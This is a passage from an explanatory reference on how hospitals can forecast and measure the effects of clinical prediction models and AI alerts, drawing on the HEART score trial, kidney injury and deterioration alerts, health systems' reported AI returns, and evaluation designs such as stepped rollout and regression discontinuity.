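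### The forecast for the HEART score

In the 2019 thesis *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, Jenniskens estimated the score's effects in Dutch emergency departments using only data from before the score's randomized trial. The calculation followed simulated patients for six weeks, adding up their costs and counting missed events, meaning heart attacks, deaths and similar outcomes among patients whom doctors had sent home without tests.

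Nobody knew how often doctors would follow the score's advice, so Jenniskens calculated the result for several rates. Informed deviation, the share of the score's mistakes that doctors correct because of other information about the patient, was also unknown. If doctors follow the advice for 80% of low-score patients with no informed deviation, they send home 80% of those who will have an event and 80% of those who won't. With 50% informed deviation, they send home 40% of those who will have an event and 90% of those who won't.

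The table gives four of the twelve scenarios, compared with usual care, which missed 16 events per 1,000 patients and cost €2,870 per patient.

| Advice followed | Informed deviation | Missed events per 1,000 patients | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | +4 | +€98 |
| 100% | 0% | −8 | +€151 |
| 50% | 75% | −11 | −€126 |
| 100% | 75% | −14 | −€112 |

Without informed deviation, following the advice more often raised the total cost. Full compliance saved €323 on each low-score patient but added €2,393 for each high-score patient, who then had more invasive tests. The forecast therefore ranged from harm and added cost to savings and the prevention of most missed events, depending entirely on how doctors responded to the score.

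### What the trial found

*Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2017) compared use of the score with usual care among 3,648 patients in nine Dutch hospitals. The score was safe, and care cost €3,061 per patient with it and €3,258 without it. The confidence interval for the €197 difference runs from a saving of €876 to an extra cost of €450.

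All twelve forecast cost differences fall inside that interval, so the trial cannot show which scenario was right. The trial also measured different things from the forecast, counting costs over three months instead of six weeks and all events instead of missed ones.

In the trial, doctors did not follow the advice for 291 of the 715 low-score patients (41%), mostly observing them for longer or admitting them instead. Only 14 low-score patients had an event within six weeks, so at least 277 of those 291 had none. Some of the extra care was still useful, because a few of these patients turned out to have other illnesses, such as an infected bile duct. Doctors gave no reason in 55% of the 291 cases and cited intuition in 24%.

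If doctors follow the advice for 59% of low-score patients, with no informed deviation, the forecast saving is roughly €40 for each of these patients instead of €323. The calculation could therefore have predicted the disappointing result with the right compliance rate. Jenniskens suggests that interviews with doctors or a small pilot could have provided that rate before the trial.

However, Jenniskens made the forecast after the trial, and several of the trial's researchers worked on it. They already knew compliance had been the problem, which may be why they varied it so carefully in the forecast. A team working before the trial might have assumed doctors would follow the advice.

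In the trial's protocol, *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*, Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) planned for 6,600 patients in ten hospitals, but one large hospital withdrew a week before the start and the trial recruited 55% of that number. They expected 17% of usual-care patients to have an event, and 22.2% did. Earlier Dutch data had shown event rates of 1.7%, 16.6% and 50.1% for low, intermediate and high scores, and the trial found 2.0%, 20.3% and 73.7%. Part of the increase probably comes from a broader definition of an event that included unstable angina. The predictions of patients' risk were reasonably good, but those of hospitals' behaviour were much less accurate.

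Poldervaart and colleagues also extrapolated their result to a national saving of €40 million a year by multiplying the €197 by about 200,000 Dutch patients with chest pain. Multiplying the ends of the confidence interval by the same number gives a range from a saving of €175 million to a loss of €90 million.

A Dutch model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery also had different results in two studies. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomized trial in which anaesthetists saw only the patient's predicted risk, and a later before-and-after study in which the software also recommended treatment. Kappen and colleagues say the difference could have been expected in retrospect. The studies also had different designs, so the recommendation may not explain the whole difference, but a forecast based on the model's accuracy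 would have been the same for both.

### Trials of alerts in hospital

Studies that measured only the result can still show which parts of an estimate are hard to get right. In the multiplication at the start of this reference, the uncertain factors are usually the share acted on and the assumed effect.

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a good test of such estimates because a routine blood measurement defines the condition and few alerts are false. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes the first randomized trial of these alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania, with 1,201 patients in the alert group and 1,192 in usual care. The groups did not differ in kidney function, dialysis or deaths after seven days. The alert failed because too few doctors acted on it. Those who received alerts did not call in more kidney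 specialists or prescribe fewer drugs that harm the kidneys.

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 adults in China that combined an alert with a bundle of recommended care. Doctors acted on the alert, and both treatment and recorded diagnoses increased. A hospital that checked only these responses would have considered the alert a success, but patients' kidney outcomes did not improve. The mistaken assumption in this trial was that the additional care would help patients.

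In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not reduce deaths, but fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse. Patients also had more specialist consultations and more dialysis. A financial projection could count the added consultations and dialysis as revenue and show a gain even though deaths did not fall.

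Alerts have done better for patients whose general condition is getting worse. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores inpatients from 0 to 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluates a Stanford programme that alerted both nurses and doctors when a patient's score passed a threshold, after which they followed a joint procedure. The researchers compared patients just above and just below the threshold, who were almost equally ill, but only those above it triggered an alert. At the threshold, alerted patients were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, be transferred to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so a forecast of either 2 or 18 points would be consistent with the result.

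A hospital that judged the index by its accuracy would probably have expected little from it. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. NEWS, which staff can work out without a computer, had a PPV at least 20% higher than the index's. At their high-risk thresholds, NEWS gave a median warning of eight hours and the index one hour. Much of Stanford's result therefore probably came from what nurses and doctors did after the alert, which is hard to estimate from past records. Staff also decide whether to call a rapid response team, and they may see less need to call one when they have just reviewed the patient.

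The CONCERN system predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' notes, because nurses who are worried about a patient check on the patient and write notes more often. Its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists the outcomes the system should reduce, including deaths, length of stay and unexpected transfers to intensive care. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or not, and published the results in 2025. The risk of death was about 36% lower with the system and stays were roughly a tenth shorter, but unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common.

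The extra transfers may be part of the reason fewer patients died, if staff moved patients to intensive care in time. A projection that counted avoided transfers as a saving would have shown a saving where the hospital had an added cost, even though the system helped patients. The Stanford study counted a transfer as a bad outcome. Before launch, a hospital has to decide whether it expects an alert to prevent intensive care or to start it sooner, because the two have opposite effects on cost.

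### How reliable are reported returns?

Large health systems have begun to publish totals for what AI earns or saves them. The organisations produced all the figures in the table themselves, and some are forecasts.

| Organisation | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | $50 million in 2026, a return of more than 3 to 1 | Forecast |
| CommonSpirit, Chicago | $100 million a year | Reported as achieved |
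| Penn Medicine, Philadelphia | $105 million by fiscal year 2028 | Forecast |
| Boston Children's Hospital | $7 million, from 60,000 hours of staff time | Reported as achieved |

The $50 million figure for Mount Sinai comes from its chief digital transformation officer, according to Becker's in *The health systems turning AI into measurable ROI*. It is not compared with an estimate of what the health system would have earned without AI, and the accounts cannot provide one. In *Mount Sinai back in the black in 2025*, Becker's reports revenue of $12.8 billion, so $50 million is about 0.4% of revenue. The operating result improved by $302 million in one year, from a loss to a small profit, and nobody could pick out a $50 million effect among changes of that size. The figure must be a sum of estimates for individual projects.

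It also matters whether the $50 million is before or after the cost of the AI. If it is before, a return of exactly 3 to 1 would leave about $33 million after costs.

CommonSpirit and its executives have described its $100 million figure in different ways. CommonSpirit (2026) attributes $100 million in "annual value" to AI and "related technologies". Its chief information officer told Becker's, in *AI at CommonSpirit*, that the organisation was "probably" generating more than $100 million in annual savings from AI and robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine clerical steps. According to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, its chief executive presented the total to investors and counted 242 AI tools. The average is about $413,000 a tool. If each had cost as much to set up as Duke's kidney disease tool, set-up alone would have come to more than $50 million, so it makes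 a large difference whether "value" is measured before or after costs.

Boston Children's $7 million figure works out to about $117 an hour. Becker's calls it "redeployed labor savings" in *Healthcare's widening AI ROI gap*, meaning staff did other work and payroll did not fall by that amount.

Vendors' claims are weaker evidence still. Mount Sinai and CommonSpirit both bought a platform from Midstream Health that looks for missed rebates and underpayments. Becker's *Mount Sinai taps AI platform to identify cost savings* cites a news release saying the platform "could generate" a fivefold return. CommonSpirit is also an investor in Midstream, according to Becker's *CommonSpirit expands AI into financial operations*, so it has an interest in the product's reputation as well as its results. Any underpayments the software recovers from insurers would also be a loss to those insurers.

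In *AI ROI slower than promised, leaders say*, several hospital informatics chiefs told Becker's that returns had been slower and smaller than vendors promised. Mark Mabus of Parkview Health in Indiana said that many early claims came from carefully selected pilot groups. David Whitling of Boulder Community Health found only modest time savings, probably because clinicians spent the time on other patient care. Their comments were mostly about generative AI, such as software that drafts notes, but a pilot with enthusiastic volunteers would also inflate the share of a predictive model's outputs that clinicians act on.

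Few organisations seem able to check such figures. *Healthcare's widening AI ROI gap* reports a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of 64 finance leaders at large American health systems and health plans. About 28 of the organisations had scaled up more than a third of their generative AI projects, and 18% of these, or about five, consistently measured the financial effect against a defined baseline. The share was 31% among organisations that had scaled up less, perhaps because a few projects are easier to track than many.

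The same survey found that roughly a third of generative AI projects from the previous two years had been paused or abandoned. Projections usually assume that a project will last. The readmission nurse's five-year budget ends $188,000 ahead but is still $172,000 behind after two years. If the programme had a one-in-three chance of stopping then, the expected gain would fall to about $68,000.

### Do hospitals that use more AI perform better?

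Aydin, Agac and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance*, used 2022 survey data from 2,979 US hospitals to look for an effect of AI on whole hospitals. They scored each hospital from 0 to 1 by how many of five AI uses it had, and compared hospitals after adjusting for the number of beds. Hospitals with more AI had more admissions but also higher expenses.

The results, once converted from a logarithmic scale, show differences far too large to be effects of software. A hospital with all five uses had total expenses about 62% higher than one with none in the same size category. That is almost $200 million a year for a hospital with average expenses of $315 million. Inpatient days were only 11% higher. The most likely explanation is that busier and more complex hospitals adopt more AI, and Aydin and colleagues warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

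The study also provides little evidence about models like the nurse's. The five uses are automating routine tasks, improving workflows, predicting patient demand, predicting staffing needs and scheduling staff, and none involves flagging an individual patient for action. The study is a poor basis for supporting or rejecting a forecast for a single model.

### How can a hospital check its own forecast?

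A hospital can start by writing down each factor in its estimate before launch and measuring as many of them as possible afterwards. The nurse's forecast of 27 averted readmissions assumed a PPV of 30% and calls that reach 60% of flagged patients. If the figures after a year were 28% and 45%, the programme would have averted 19 readmissions, assuming calls worked as well as forecast. The hospital could work this out from its own records, without a control group, and would also learn that the calls need more attention than the model. For a model that advises clinicians, the hospital also needs the record of each decision that Yang and colleagues recommend keeping.

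Measuring the remaining factor, the effect of acting on the score, requires a comparison with similar patients who did not get the service. Many hospitals only compare the months before and after launch. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes a pilot of a model that predicts length of stay. Between June and August 2025, stays for patients with complicated discharges were 5% to 10% shorter than each unit's earlier average. Without other units for comparison, the season, a change in staffing or a different mix of patients could explain a difference of that size. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, distrust most earlier studies of electronic warning scores for the same reason.

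In a randomized rollout, chance decides which patients or units get the service. The nurse has time for four calls a day, so each morning the hospital could pick four patients at random from the eight with the highest scores. The nurse would still make four calls a day, but would reach slightly lower-risk patients on average. Such a trial would take one hospital more than four years, but five similar hospitals could enrol enough patients in about 11 months.

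Randomly assigning individual patients works for telephone calls but less well for alerts on a ward, because nurses who learn from an alert what to look for will look for it in their other patients too. This shrinks the difference between the groups. The CONCERN trial assigned whole units instead, but units may differ to begin with, and a hospital with only four or six cannot rely on chance to balance them.

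In a stepped introduction, every unit or hospital starts with usual care, and they switch to the model one after another in random order. Comparing each one with itself before the switch and with those that have not yet switched separates the effect of the model from changes over time. A hospital that has already decided to use the model everywhere can do this at little extra cost, since it probably could not launch everywhere on the same day anyway.

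The HEART trial used this design, with one hospital switching every six weeks. The next table shows how much adjusting for time and for differences between hospitals changed the results.

| Outcome | Usual care | With the score | Simple difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the emergency department within four hours | 30.9% | 34.8% | +3.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Had an outpatient visit within three months | 59.8% | 69.6% | +9.8 points | −0.9 points |
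| Had a cardiac event within six weeks | 22.2% | 18.9% | −3.3 points | −1.3 points |

Discharges were faster and outpatient visits much more frequent after the score was introduced, but both differences almost disappear after the adjustment. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the score's effects. The €197 saving is exactly the difference between the two average costs, so it appears not to include this adjustment and may partly reflect the same changes over time.

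When a hospital introduces alerts to its units in stages, staff who move between units can make the effect harder to measure. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a protocol for a staged introduction in six units of an American hospital, notes that nurses spend most of the day in one unit while doctors visit many. A doctor who has got used to the alerts in one unit may treat patients differently in a unit that does not have them yet.

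The Stanford method, called regression discontinuity, needs no random assignment. Analysts plot the outcome against the score, fit one line to the patients below the threshold and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. For example, suppose 20% of patients just below the threshold deteriorate, and extending the lower line gives 21% just above it. If only 14% of patients just above the threshold deteriorate, the alert probably lowered the rate by seven percentage points. Comparing everyone above the threshold with everyone below it would make the alert look harmful, because the patients above it are sicker.

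The method fails if staff can influence which side of the threshold a patient falls on, for example by delaying the entry of a worrying blood pressure. It also fails if the same threshold triggers something else, such as an automatic transfer. It measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, who may respond differently from those with the highest scores.

The nurse's calls stop after the fourth-ranked patient each day, so comparing patients ranked third and fourth with those ranked fifth and sixth gives 500 patients on each side of the cutoff in a year. With that many patients, the hospital could reliably detect a difference in readmission rates only if it were about eight percentage points or more, and the forecast implies a difference of less than three. If the hospital collected data for long enough or pooled it with other hospitals, the comparison would show what a call near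 the cutoff is worth, which the hospital needs to know before hiring a second nurse.

None of these designs makes it easy to measure the financial effect directly, because costs vary so much from patient to patient. The HEART trial's interval for the cost difference extends about €660 either side of its centre, and narrowing that to €100 would have taken about 44 times as many patients. A single hospital will usually get a better estimate by measuring readmissions, calls and bed-days and multiplying them by its own variable costs and payments.
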